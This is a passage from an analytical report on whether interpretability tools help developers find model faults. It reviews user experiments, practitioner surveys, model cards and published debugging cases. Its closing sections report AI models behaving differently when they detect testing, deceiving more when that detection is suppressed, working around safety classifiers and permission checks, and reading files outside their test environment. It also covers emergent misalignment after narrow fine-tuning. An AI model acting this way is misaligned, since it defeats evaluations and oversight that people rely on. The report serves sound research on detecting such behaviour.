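*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison that Kaur's 2020 survey with other researchers lacked. It randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and gave them all the same census data, with the missing ages and redundant education columns. One group had no ready-made explanations and had to find or write code for any they wanted. Two groups saw fixed charts, one from an additive model and the other from SHAP. The last two used interactive tools, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool.

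The researchers expected the fixed charts to encourage *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. The idea comes from the theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people have too little time and information to weigh every option. They hoped interactive tools would make people think harder, and tested this with five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as which single change would switch a prediction from low income to high.

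| Group | Minutes on the questions | Effort reported (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| Additive model charts | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

People did worse with every tool than without any. The interactive interfaces took more effort to use than the fixed charts, and people needed more hints with them, but they spent no more time on the questions and gave no more correct answers. One user of the What-If Tool complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". Google offers this tool to help developers understand their models, so the result is direct evidence against part of its claim.

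The four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%, little better than chance. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40% on average.

This also complicates the satisficing explanation. Kaur and colleagues treated three of the five options as plausible, meaning that a quick glance or a common assumption could lead someone to them. People with tools chose one of these between 55% and 65% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of satisficing. But people clicking at random would have chosen one 60% of the time. Some participants may have settled for an answer that seemed good enough, and others may barely have tried. All participants received the same $25 gift card however well they did, and the researchers acknowledge that paying for performance might have improved the results.

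Random assignment should have spread careless people evenly among the groups, unless they were more likely to quit the version that required code, which would have left mostly diligent people in that group. The groups finished with 22 to 25 people each, so a large imbalance from dropouts is less likely.

The experiment in effect compared having explanations at once with having to look for them, so it does not show that explanations themselves do harm. The group without tools had code for ranking the features and a link to software for explaining single predictions. For one question, the hint contained a chart that the other groups could see from the start. The people who had to look for explanations read more documentation, wrote more code and spent about 15 minutes longer on the questions, so they may have done better because they worked harder.

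People with more machine learning experience were no less likely to settle for an explanation that seemed good enough. Those who had spent more hours using interpretability tools were slightly less likely to choose a wrong answer that looked obvious on a chart. People who answered more questions correctly tended to be less confident in their answers and more willing to believe that the data contained errors. Kaur and colleagues therefore suggest that tools should require a moderate amount of effort. The lender could easily try this by having the developer sketch the postcode graph she expects before opening the real one. A sharp drop in one district would then contradict her sketch, making it harder for her to invent a reason for the drop.

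### Experiments in which explanations helped

LIME's creators had much better results in 2016. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and the other for a wolf without snow.

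The students judged the classifier before and after seeing which parts of each photograph LIME highlighted. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. Three independent evaluators read the answers to decide who had mentioned snow, so the experiment measured whether people found the fault.

But the students answered the same questions about the same ten photographs twice. Some might have worked out the role of snow on a second look without help, and being asked again may have hinted that they had missed something. The students also never judged a classifier that worked properly, so an explanation that made people distrust every model would have done equally well in this test.

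In two further experiments, the researchers recruited people online who had no training in machine learning. The classifiers in these experiments told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first was trained on old newsgroup posts and had learned to use email headers and the names of frequent authors. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same newsgroups but only 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. A developer who compared only the held-out scores would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. People who saw explanations of both classifiers side by side were good at picking the better one, whether the explanations came from LIME or from a simpler method.

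In the other experiment, people looked at explanations of the worse classifier and marked words that it should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and showed it to new people, for three rounds in all. Participants spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each round, and the classifier became much better at classifying the new web pages, which none of them had seen.

This experiment is some of the strongest evidence for the guidance, because the researchers measured whether the model improved, not only whether people felt they understood it. It is also close to the lender's goal of a model that still works when the records from the closed branch no longer apply. The main gap is that nobody did the same task with a plain list of the classifier's most influential words, so it doesn't show how much LIME's explanations of single predictions contributed.

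### Transparent models and unusual mistakes

If post-hoc explanations distract people, a model they can read directly might help them more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models in each comparison behaved identically and differed only in how many features they used and whether participants could see their workings, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from what they saw.

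People who saw a transparent model with few features understood it better, in that they were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when following it was beneficial. When the model made a sizable mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

At the lender, a clerk might type an income of £300,000 instead of £30,000. A loan officer who sees only the application and the score may wonder why someone so rich wants such a small loan. An officer who also sees the model's weights may focus on checking how the score follows from the inputs and miss the typo, because the model calculated the score correctly from the wrong income.

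These participants had to decide how far to rely on single predictions, whereas a developer has to find a flaw in the model itself. The graph of an additive model might show a developer the flaw directly, as it showed the spike at age 38. The experiments therefore don't refute Rudin's argument for readable models, but they weaken one of the main reasons for wanting such models, because they show that making a model readable isn't enough to make its mistakes easier to notice.

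### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because some faults were more obvious than others. The husky classifier relied on snow in every photograph, and 12 of the 27 students had suspected this before they saw an explanation. The researchers also asked them how the classifier told the animals apart, which is nearly the same as asking them to name the fault. In the census study, participants had to describe the relationship between age and income, which they could do by reading the graph aloud. The duplicate job categories were harder still to notice, because participants had to realise that three labels meant the same thing, and a bar chart of importance wouldn't show that.

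The experiments don't show that developers do better than lay people. Lay people improved the newsgroup classifier because the task needed only ordinary knowledge, such as that an email header has nothing to do with belief in God. Data scientists struggled with charts whose units they couldn't describe and whose faults looked like facts about the economy. Success seems to depend on whether the reader knows what the model ought to use. At the lender, the person who knows this may be a loan officer who remembers the closed branch, even if they have never heard of SHAP.

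The apparent benefit of explanations also depends on what is measured. In the husky experiment, a fall in trust was a success because the classifier was bad. In the tests with planted faults, some explanations also made people more doubtful of dog-breed classifiers, including sound ones. Trust ratings can't distinguish a useful warning from general unease unless people also rate a model that works. The experiments that measured accuracy found smaller benefits or none, and participants could feel well informed and still be wrong.

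Finally, the studies compared the tools with different alternatives. LIME's creators compared people with themselves a few minutes earlier, so the alternative to an explanation was in effect no further work. The 2024 experiment compared the tool with 20 minutes of someone's own investigation. An explanation could easily be better than no further work but worse than those 20 minutes. A chart probably helps a developer who would otherwise glance at an accuracy figure and ship the model, but it may lead one who would otherwise have spent the afternoon in the data to stop too early.

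All of these experiments used conventional models, so people who debug a language-model assistant might behave differently. A written chain of thought is easier to read than a chart in log-odds, which removes one source of error. But it also gives developers a plausible explanation, which participants in the census survey had to make up for themselves. The developer whose assistant invented a missed payment might read a fluent account of how it checked the applicant's record, find nothing odd, and never verify whose record it was.

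## What practitioners report and what public records show

The people in those experiments used guidance and tools because researchers asked them to. Evidence about what developers do at work comes mostly from interviews and surveys. In an August 2026 review, Deng and colleagues examined 161 studies of responsible AI in industry, covering fairness, privacy and safety as well as interpretability. They conclude that practitioners are more aware of responsible AI than they were in 2019 and use more of the published tools and guidelines. But most of the studies also describe people who lack the training or support to use this guidance well.

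### How the review selected its studies

Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched four computer science databases by keyword, ran narrower searches in others such as PubMed and Web of Science, and followed citations from paper to paper until they found nothing new. They accepted peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that met three conditions:

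- The researchers gathered evidence from people, for example through interviews or surveys.
- At least some of those people worked in industry.
- The study was about AI and not about software in general.

These rules exclude studies that only examine published documents, so the review can show what practitioners say about their documentation but not what the documents contain.

| Method | Papers | Average number of participants |
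|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiries, in which researchers observe and question people as they work | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Some papers used more than one method. For example, 18 of the 26 workshop papers also included interviews.

The review is a preprint, and some of its figures can't be right. For interview sample sizes, it reports a mean of 27, a range of 12 to 55 and a standard deviation of 25.79, but with that mean and range, the standard deviation can't be much more than √((55 − 27)(27 − 12)), or about 20.5. In one place it reports that about 80% of the papers had participants from the United States, and in another that 38% recruited there. These errors don't undermine its main themes, but its counts are best treated as approximate.

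Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft publishes some of the guidance in question. All nine have also written papers that qualified for the review, so they know the field well but are assessing it as insiders.

### From improvised work to routine work

In studies from before 2022, practitioners mostly improvised their own interpretability methods, with little guidance or support from their employers. Studies since 2023 more often describe interpretability work as a regular part of the job. Some organisations now set explicit goals for explaining their models, and some run internal audits of transparency. In healthcare and finance, managers increasingly assign people to design explanations with domain experts. Habiba and colleagues interviewed practitioners in Germany, who described formal requirements from regulators, clients, risk managers and internal ethics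 policies.

Deng and colleagues describe a similar change in the use of toolkits. Before 2022, few practitioners knew packages such as Google's What-If Tool or IBM's AI Fairness 360, so researchers often had to introduce a tool during the study before asking about it. Since 2023, more participants have already been using toolkits when they joined a study, and some have adapted them. Habiba and colleagues found that practitioners customised SHAP and LIME explanations to show the features that mattered most to their stakeholders.

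Customising an explanation can make it more useful to one reader and less useful to another. The lender's developer might cut a SHAP chart from 30 features to the five that a loan officer usually discusses with applicants. The officer would find the chart easier to read, but neither of them would see the postcode if it isn't one of the five.

The evidence for a trend in interpretability work is weaker than one would expect from 161 studies. Deng and colleagues cite seven studies each for the earlier and later periods, and at least one of the later studies is mainly about fairness. The interviewees also differed between studies. Companies have created more specialist jobs in responsible AI, so a recent sample may include more specialists, who would know the tools even if the average developer still didn't. But Deng and colleagues also report growing awareness outside these jobs, so a difference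 in who was interviewed is less likely to explain the whole change.

In one study in the review, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is better evidence of change over time than the review's other studies provide, but it concerns how important people thought ethics was, not whether they could explain a model.

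### Interpretability at 20 companies

The most detailed account of interpretability work from either period is the earlier *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), which is based on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, averaging 52 minutes each. Seventeen were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and several worked on credit or medical models. The researchers recruited them through acquaintances and referrals, and invited only people who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate a model's results. The study is therefore a good guide to what such work involves, but it can't show how many companies do it.

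Hong and colleagues sorted the people involved into three roles. Model builders design and test the model. Model breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for problems the builders might miss. Model consumers use the results. One person can have more than one role, and much of the work is conversation between people in different roles.

These conversations often began before a model existed. Participants in finance asked business analysts which features made sense for judging credit. At one bank, data scientists designed features with the compliance team, which made it easier to win that team's trust when it later had to approve the model. At the lender, someone at such a meeting might mention that the closed branch once lent to almost anyone. The developer could then deal with the branch's records before training, without needing an explanation tool to find them.

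While building a model, participants examined it by testing particular cases, ranking features and comparing several versions of the model. One consultant found that the most important features were usually obvious, and that the fifth or sixth was more likely to reveal something new. Postcode in the lender's model could easily be such a feature, since it may rank fairly low if the closed branch's district supplies few applicants.

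Many participants had tried LIME and SHAP but were generally uneasy about them because the results could be unstable and hard to understand. One data scientist in banking called LIME "highly volatile" because its explanations changed with the random seed and the chosen features. He found SHAP more consistent but wasn't sure it was good enough. His experience is consistent with LIME's use of random sampling, and shows that the instability was large enough to concern a practitioner.

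Participants complained more about gaps in the tools. They compared models constantly, but had no established method or common tools for doing so. Once a model was in use, they often couldn't tell whether an error came from the model or from the software around it. One lead data scientist said the "grueling part" was working out which one had the problem and then finding the right people to fix it. An attribution method can't settle this, because it takes the model's inputs as given, even if a script scrambled them before they reached the model.

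Hong and colleagues also found that participants wanted explanations for more than debugging. Nearly all wanted to gain confidence in their own models, but many said that persuading others to trust the models often came first. A bank's head of AI said his sales representatives were eager for explanations of refused loans so they could turn refusals into approvals. Some participants thought that including an explanation could reassure people simply by showing that the team had been careful.

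This makes reports of use harder to interpret. A developer may value SHAP because its charts satisfy the compliance team, and she could honestly tell an interviewer that it helps her. But a chart can persuade a colleague even if it misrepresents the model. In the sales representatives' case, an unfaithful explanation could do harm because they would advise applicants to change things that don't affect the score.

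One participant had a more reliable way to earn trust. Her team constrained its models so that a higher grade or test score could never lower a prediction. Google similarly advises developers to build expert knowledge into a model. She could guarantee this constraint to the people who used the models, and they could benefit from it without understanding the whole model.

### Who receives the explanations

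For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed two groups to find out who uses explanations in deployed systems. The first group consisted of teams in technology and finance that weren't using explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led about 20 interviews with them and asked, among other things, whether explainability would help with their problems. People may readily say yes when a supplier asks this, so these interviews are weak evidence of demand.

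The second group is more informative. It included roughly 30 people at about 20 organisations, and a third of them worked for non-profits such as universities and think tanks. The interviewers asked them whether their organisations used explanations and how they decided when and where to use them. Most deployed explanations went to machine learning engineers debugging their own models, and few reached the people the models affected.

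This supports part of Google's claim, since engineers were using explanations for the purpose it describes. It doesn't show how often they found bugs they would otherwise have missed. It also suggests that companies were doing less to communicate explanations to users than to analyse trained models, although Google gives ten points on the first and a single instruction on the second.

The researchers followed this up with a one-day workshop on explaining models to people outside the development team, described in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020). They brought together academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers because they thought these groups had talked to each other too little about explanations. They wanted to develop a shared language and discuss why the explanations in use fell short of the goal of transparency.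 The participants had agreed to spend a day on the subject, so the workshop is better evidence of which problems such groups face than of how common those problems are.

### How product teams use Google's guidebook

Google also publishes the *People + AI Guidebook*, a guideline for designers and product teams. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim and colleagues studied how industry practitioners use it. According to the summary of the results in *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2024), practitioners used the guidebook not only to design products but also to teach themselves and others, to explain problems to colleagues and win their support, and as a basis for their own internal resources. Deng and colleagues add that practitioners said the guidebook showed them risks to customers that they had overlooked.

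An audit of finished products would miss most of these uses. Suppose a designer at the lender uses a chapter of the guidebook to persuade her manager to let refused applicants correct mistakes in their records. The product changes, but nobody could trace the change to the guidebook without asking her.

The report about overlooked risks is the closest this study comes to evidence of benefit, but the guidebook's users can't know whether they would have noticed the same risks without it. A team that spends an afternoon discussing what could go wrong will probably think of something new whichever document it uses.

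### What gets in the way

Of the 161 papers Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 report that practitioners lack knowledge or training. A similar number report that companies give responsible AI too little priority, and more than 100 describe tools or guidance as too general for practitioners' work.

These counts show that the obstacles are widespread, but not how much harm they do. Researchers in this field usually ask participants about challenges, as Hong and colleagues did, and people who are asked will name some. A paper also counts the same whether its participants described a minor annoyance or a reason to abandon the work.

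The reports about training are more convincing when they describe a specific mistake. In one study, practitioners who wanted to prevent discrimination by sex deleted the column for sex, the same mistake the loan developer makes when she deletes the postcode. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant, then used some of the results to justify the model. Both groups were using tools or methods that the guidance recommends, and both could have reported in a survey that they had tested their models for fairness. Researchers have directly observed similar misuse of interpretability tools.

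Training is a problem on both sides of the conversations that Hong and colleagues described. Data scientists often haven't learned how to explain SHAP or LIME results to managers and compliance staff, and people trained in law or design struggle to turn a policy into something an engineer can build. A toolkit that produces better charts would solve only part of this problem.

Participants in two recent studies said deadlines had limited them to surface-level checks for bias, although they knew how to do more. Teams often have to fit this work into a model-building schedule that someone else has set. This is harder for small companies, which may be struggling to survive and have no specialist team.

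The third obstacle is the most relevant to what companies publish. Deng and colleagues cite a survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. It found that organisations still struggled to apply big technology companies' guidelines, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development. The executives surveyed may not know what their developers do every day, but in interviews from 2024 and 2025, practitioners describe a similar difficulty with their companies' internal policies.

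Existing tools also concentrate on a model's outputs. Practitioners found little to help them with earlier steps, such as labelling data or choosing features. The lender's fault began at one of those steps, when somebody decided to use all ten years of loans. Only 19 of the 161 papers propose something designed for a particular application, field or stage of development. One of them describes Farsight, a tool that Wang and colleagues built with ten practitioners to help people identify possible harms while drafting a product based on a language model.

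Ruster (2025), another literature review, finds a mismatch between the obstacles, which come from whole organisations and systems, and the proposed solutions, which are narrow technical methods. A better attribution method won't give a developer more time to investigate a model, although a faster one might help a little.

The evidence on language models is much thinner, because most studies are about older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the work may be very different. The few studies of generative AI suggest that it has made the shortage of knowledge worse. Designers find these systems more opaque than earlier models and aren't sure what would count as a fair output.

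When a company builds on somebody else's model, the information needed to debug it may be split between the company and its supplier. The supplier may know how it trained the model but have no access to the company's customer records, and the company doesn't know how the supplier made its choices. In the case of the lender's rented assistant, the supplier can inspect the model's activations and the lender can look up the applicant's file, but debugging the letter about the missed payment may require both.

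### Whether guidelines have had an impact

Sadek and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that guidelines "currently fail to impact practice". They give five reasons, including abstract principles, conflicting values and a lack of advocates for this work inside companies. Deng and colleagues, however, report that practitioners increasingly adopt guidelines and tools. The two groups reviewed different material and define success differently, so their conclusions do not necessarily conflict.

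| | Deng and colleagues | Sadek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What practitioners do and what hinders them | Why guidelines have little effect, and what might help |
| Material | 161 studies of practitioners | Academic, industry and regulatory sources that describe a problem with the principles |
| Guidance covered | Principles, company policies, documentation and toolkits | Mainly high-level principles |
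| Sign of success | Practitioners know about the guidance and use it | The guidance changes decisions and systems |
| Date | Studies up to August 2025 | Submitted in April 2023, accepted in January 2024 |

Sadek and colleagues searched for "Responsible AI" with words such as "limitations", "problems" and "gaps", and found 466 results. They discarded any source that didn't describe a problem with the principles, and collected 13 limitations from the rest. They then dropped limitations that appeared in fewer than ten sources or weren't clearly defined, which left five. This is a sensible way to find the most common complaints, but a search for problems can't show how often guidelines work. They also describe their study as not empirical.

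The main direct evidence Sadek and colleagues give that guidelines have no effect is a 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues on the ACM code of ethics. Sadek and colleagues describe the code as one of responsible AI ethics, but it covers computing in general. One small experiment on such a code doesn't justify the claim that guidelines in general fail to affect practice.

Some of their examples support a more modest conclusion. They criticise Meta for applying its principle of transparency and control through a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" while not letting users avoid topics that keep them on the app for too long. If the principle led to the button, it did change the product. They are really objecting that the change was small and cost the company little, which is a fair criticism but a different one. The results they cite on Google's guidebook also suggest that practitioners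 use some guidance.

The two reviews mostly agree about the obstacles. Both describe advice that is too abstract, work split among many people, and companies that reward speed. Sadek and colleagues quote a developer from an earlier interview study who had read many sets of principles and asked, "how do I translate them in practice?" Deng and colleagues found people asking much the same thing in 2025.

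Timing could explain some of the remaining difference. About two thirds of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed appeared in 2023 or later, so Sadek and colleagues could have used few of them. But newer studies of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, because most of them record whether people say they use guidance, and Sadek and colleagues want to know whether it changes what developers build. It is quite possible that more developers are using guidelines but building much the same systems as before.

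### What developers write in model cards

Deng and colleagues found that practitioners increasingly use structured documentation such as model cards, and that some now have performance targets that include good documentation. Anyone can check some of this by reading the cards that developers publish and seeing which parts they filled in.

In 2024, Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Developers were most likely to complete the section on training and least likely to complete those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Someone who downloaded one of these models might therefore learn how it was trained, but not how well it worked or where it failed.

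The gap probably reflects how much work each section takes. Developers already know which data and settings they used to train a model, but to describe its limitations they have to look for faults and then admit to them. The lender's developer could accurately describe her ten years of loan records in half an hour, but she had to find the fault before she could write "scores are unreliable for applicants from one district".

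These records don't show that practitioners exaggerated in interviews. Many interviewees were describing internal documents that outsiders never see, and Hugging Face hosts models from students, hobbyists and academics as well as companies. Still, the empty sections are good evidence that publishing a template isn't enough to get people to do the work it asks for.

Counting completed sections also makes the cards look better than they are. "This model may be biased" would count as an entry under limitations, even though it could be true of almost any model. To find out whether an entry is useful, somebody would have to test the model and compare the results with the card.

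Liang and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of documentation. They wrote detailed cards for a few dozen popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that weekly downloads tended to rise moderately afterwards. This is more informative than comparing well-documented models with the rest, because the best-known developers probably write better cards and would attract more downloads anyway. The increase suggests that people choosing a model pay some attention to its documentation.

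But more downloads don't mean that people understood the models better or chose more suitable ones. A good card should sometimes reduce downloads. If the lender published its loan model with a clear warning about the closed branch, another lender might decide not to use it, and the card would have served its purpose even though it led to fewer downloads.

### Why adoption is not benefit

Suppose that a share $a$ of development teams uses an interpretability tool. A team with the tool finds a given fault with probability $p_1$, and a team without it finds the fault with probability $p_0$. Across all teams, the average probability of finding the fault is

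$$a\,p_1 + (1 - a)\,p_0 = p_0 + a(p_1 - p_0)$$

Surveys and interviews mostly provide evidence about adoption, $a$. The tool helps only if teams find a larger share of faults with it ($p_1$) than without it ($p_0$). In an invented example, teams without the tool find half of all faults. If teams with it find 60%, raising adoption from 20% to 60% raises the average from 52% to 56%. If they find only 40%, because the charts reassure them too early, the same rise lowers the average from 48% to 44%. The second case is plausible because practitioners with ready-made explanations answered fewer questions correctly in the 2024 experiment than those without.

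Comparing teams that use interpretability tools with teams that don't would probably make the tools look more useful than they are. Teams that adopt them probably have more time, better training and managers who care about faults, so they would find more faults even if the tools did nothing.

Adoption is at least weak evidence of benefit, since a team that spends weeks adapting SHAP to its own product must be getting something from it. But the interviews suggest that the team might be getting benefits such as a colleague's trust, a customer's approval or a regulator's acceptance, which don't require it to find a fault.

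Deng and colleagues worry about this themselves. They cite Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up formal procedures. Courts often accepted the procedures as evidence that an employer had been careful, even when it treated its workers much as before. The reviewers see early signs of a similar pattern in AI, where practitioners say documentation and explainability checks can turn into box-ticking. The lender could attach a SHAP chart to every refused application and pass an audit of its paperwork while the model kept marking down applicants from the closed branch's district.

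## Developers' own reports of faults found and fixed

The best evidence for Google's claim would be cases where developers used the recommended methods to find and fix real faults. Companies and researchers sometimes publish accounts of such cases. The strength of this evidence depends on who first noticed the fault, what the tool added, whether anyone tested the fix, and whether a simpler check would have been enough.

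### Two early cases

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could treat low-risk patients at home. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients had in fact died less often in the records, because doctors had usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that followed the model might have sent them home without that care.

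A team in the 1990s had already seen the same pattern in a set of readable rules trained on the same records. The team also had a more accurate neural network, but decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too, along with others that nobody could see. The readable rules therefore changed a decision, which happened in few of the later cases. Comparing death rates for patients with and without asthma would have revealed the pattern in minutes, but only if somebody had thought to check asthma. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't have helped, because those patients had received the same intensive care.

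A further test also strengthens the case of the 2019 classifier whose heat map highlighted a photographer's tag on horse pictures. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, and the classifier classified it as a horse. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, which came from a public benchmark that many researchers had used for years. Anyone who looked through the horse pictures could have spotted the tag, but apparently nobody had thought it mattered.

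### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They discovered this behavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment, by asking the model questions, before anyone had looked inside it for a cause.

OpenAI then looked for one. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with other bad training data, such as wrong health advice, and with reinforcement learning. They compared models before and after the bad training, using a sparse autoencoder with about two million features:

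1. They measured how much each feature's activation had changed and kept the features that had changed most.
2. They strengthened or weakened each of these features while the model wrote many answers, and graded the answers for misbehaviour.

A feature the researchers labelled "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the models trained on bad examples behave better. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. This suggests that the bad examples had strengthened a character the model could already imitate, which would explain why training on code affected its answers on other subjects.

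This has some independent support. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes how participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme found similar features in Llama and Qwen models before they learned of OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also reports that several of the features that had weakened most were related to being a helpful assistant, and that reactivating them made the model behave well again.

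Repairing the model was much simpler than explaining the fault. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples, which a developer could do without knowing about the toxic persona. For models that write out their reasoning, the explanation could also be easy to find, since some chains of thought mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". OpenAI cautions that reading chains of thought may not stay this useful, and GPT-4o doesn't produce any. For GPT-4o, the autoencoder provided an explanation that nobody could have read in the model's output, and it might also help developers detect the problem during later fine-tuning.

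OpenAI deliberately chose the bad training data for these research models, but nobody planted the broad misbehaviour that resulted, so the case is closer to a real fault than most tests with planted faults. A lender that fine-tuned its assistant on badly written letters could run into something similar. Its developer's best first check would be to ask the assistant about subjects other than letters, since questions outside the training topic exposed the original problem.

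### Tracing one bad answer to its features

OpenAI's comparison requires a good earlier version of the model, which a developer may not have. It also selects features by how much their activation changed, but a large change can have little effect on what the model writes. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead start from the bad answers and estimate how much each feature contributed to them.

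The usual estimate of this kind multiplies a feature's activation $a_i$ by the gradient of the answer's log-probability:

$$\text{contribution}_i \approx a_i \, \frac{\partial \log p(\text{answer})}{\partial a_i}$$

Suppose bad training raises feature A from 0 to 10 and feature B from 0 to 1. Each unit of A adds 0.01 to the log-probability of a bad answer, and each unit of B adds 0.5. A ranks first by change, but B ranks first by contribution because it adds 0.5 in total and A adds only 0.1.

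This is also feature attribution, but applied to the model's internal features instead of its inputs. The gradient can still mislead when removing a feature changes the activation a lot, so a developer would have to weaken feature B and see whether the bad answer went away. The method helps by narrowing two million candidates down to a number she can test, provided the autoencoder contains the right feature.

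### What Anthropic found inside its models before release

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and several of its 2026 cards include "white-box" analysis, which examines the model's internal activity. The most distinctive findings are about whether a model can tell it is being tested, which can make its test results misleadingly good.

During the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that these revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in the transcript. The autoencoders' training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods,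 including changes to the prompt.

Anthropic measured how much a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and running the tests again. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in Opus 4.6, according to the passages of the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in earlier models, allthings.how reports. Fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the standard audit of Opus 4.7 mentioned evaluation, so searching them for the word would have been falsely reassuring.

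I think this is the best case for internal analysis in any of the system cards, because it is hard to think of a simpler check that could replace it. Developers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't be sure the model won't detect that it is being tested. A weakness of the experiment is that steering can disturb a model in unintended ways, which could account for some of the extra deception. Steering just as strongly in random directions would show how much.

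Anthropic also used internal features to search training records for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the model's system card, describes an automated pipeline that flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of getting around security measures. In some episodes where an early version broke a rule, features related to concealment were active even though the model's written reasoning left its intention unclear.

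A percentile threshold is a good way to choose which transcripts to read, but the number of flags doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves. If the threshold comes from the same transcripts, the pipeline will flag about 1% of them for each feature even if the model behaves perfectly, so someone still has to read the flagged ones. Bowne-Anderson also notes that the tool Anthropic used to put activations into words may confabulate, and that the company relied on it most when the same concept appeared in its output at many positions.

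An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, a fault anyone could see in its answers. Searching the training data for English questions with non-English replies might well have found the same examples as the autoencoders did, and it would have taken much less work than training a network to describe activations.

### Whether the findings changed a decision

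According to allthings.how, Anthropic wrote that the finding about deception needed more work and that it hadn't fully resolved the matter before releasing Opus 4.7. The company had also asked another model, Mythos Preview, to comment on a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, and that review cited time pressure and unanswered questions about these results. The finding may have influenced later research.

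Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release, the most drastic release decision in the series. Anthropic says it did so because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and Bowne-Anderson's *Overview* specifies its cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic would presumably have made the same decision without analyzing the model's features.

Most of the faults listed in later system cards were found by more ordinary methods, such as monitoring and outside testing. Anthropic reports in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, that it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while monitoring its own staff's use. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. An outside tester saw the model read files outside its test environment. Anthropic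 put the white-box analysis in the chapter on the assessment's reliability, which seems right because the method is better at checking test results than at finding new faults.

In the same card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations increased its uncertainty. In June, Anthropic (2026) had reported that the previous version handled some conversations about self-harm worse than earlier models. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

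Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the card for Mythos 5.1, keeps the risk at "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) bases its claim of better alignment on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to the audit. Developers can therefore use an incident to improve the next round of testing even when nobody has explained what happened inside the model.

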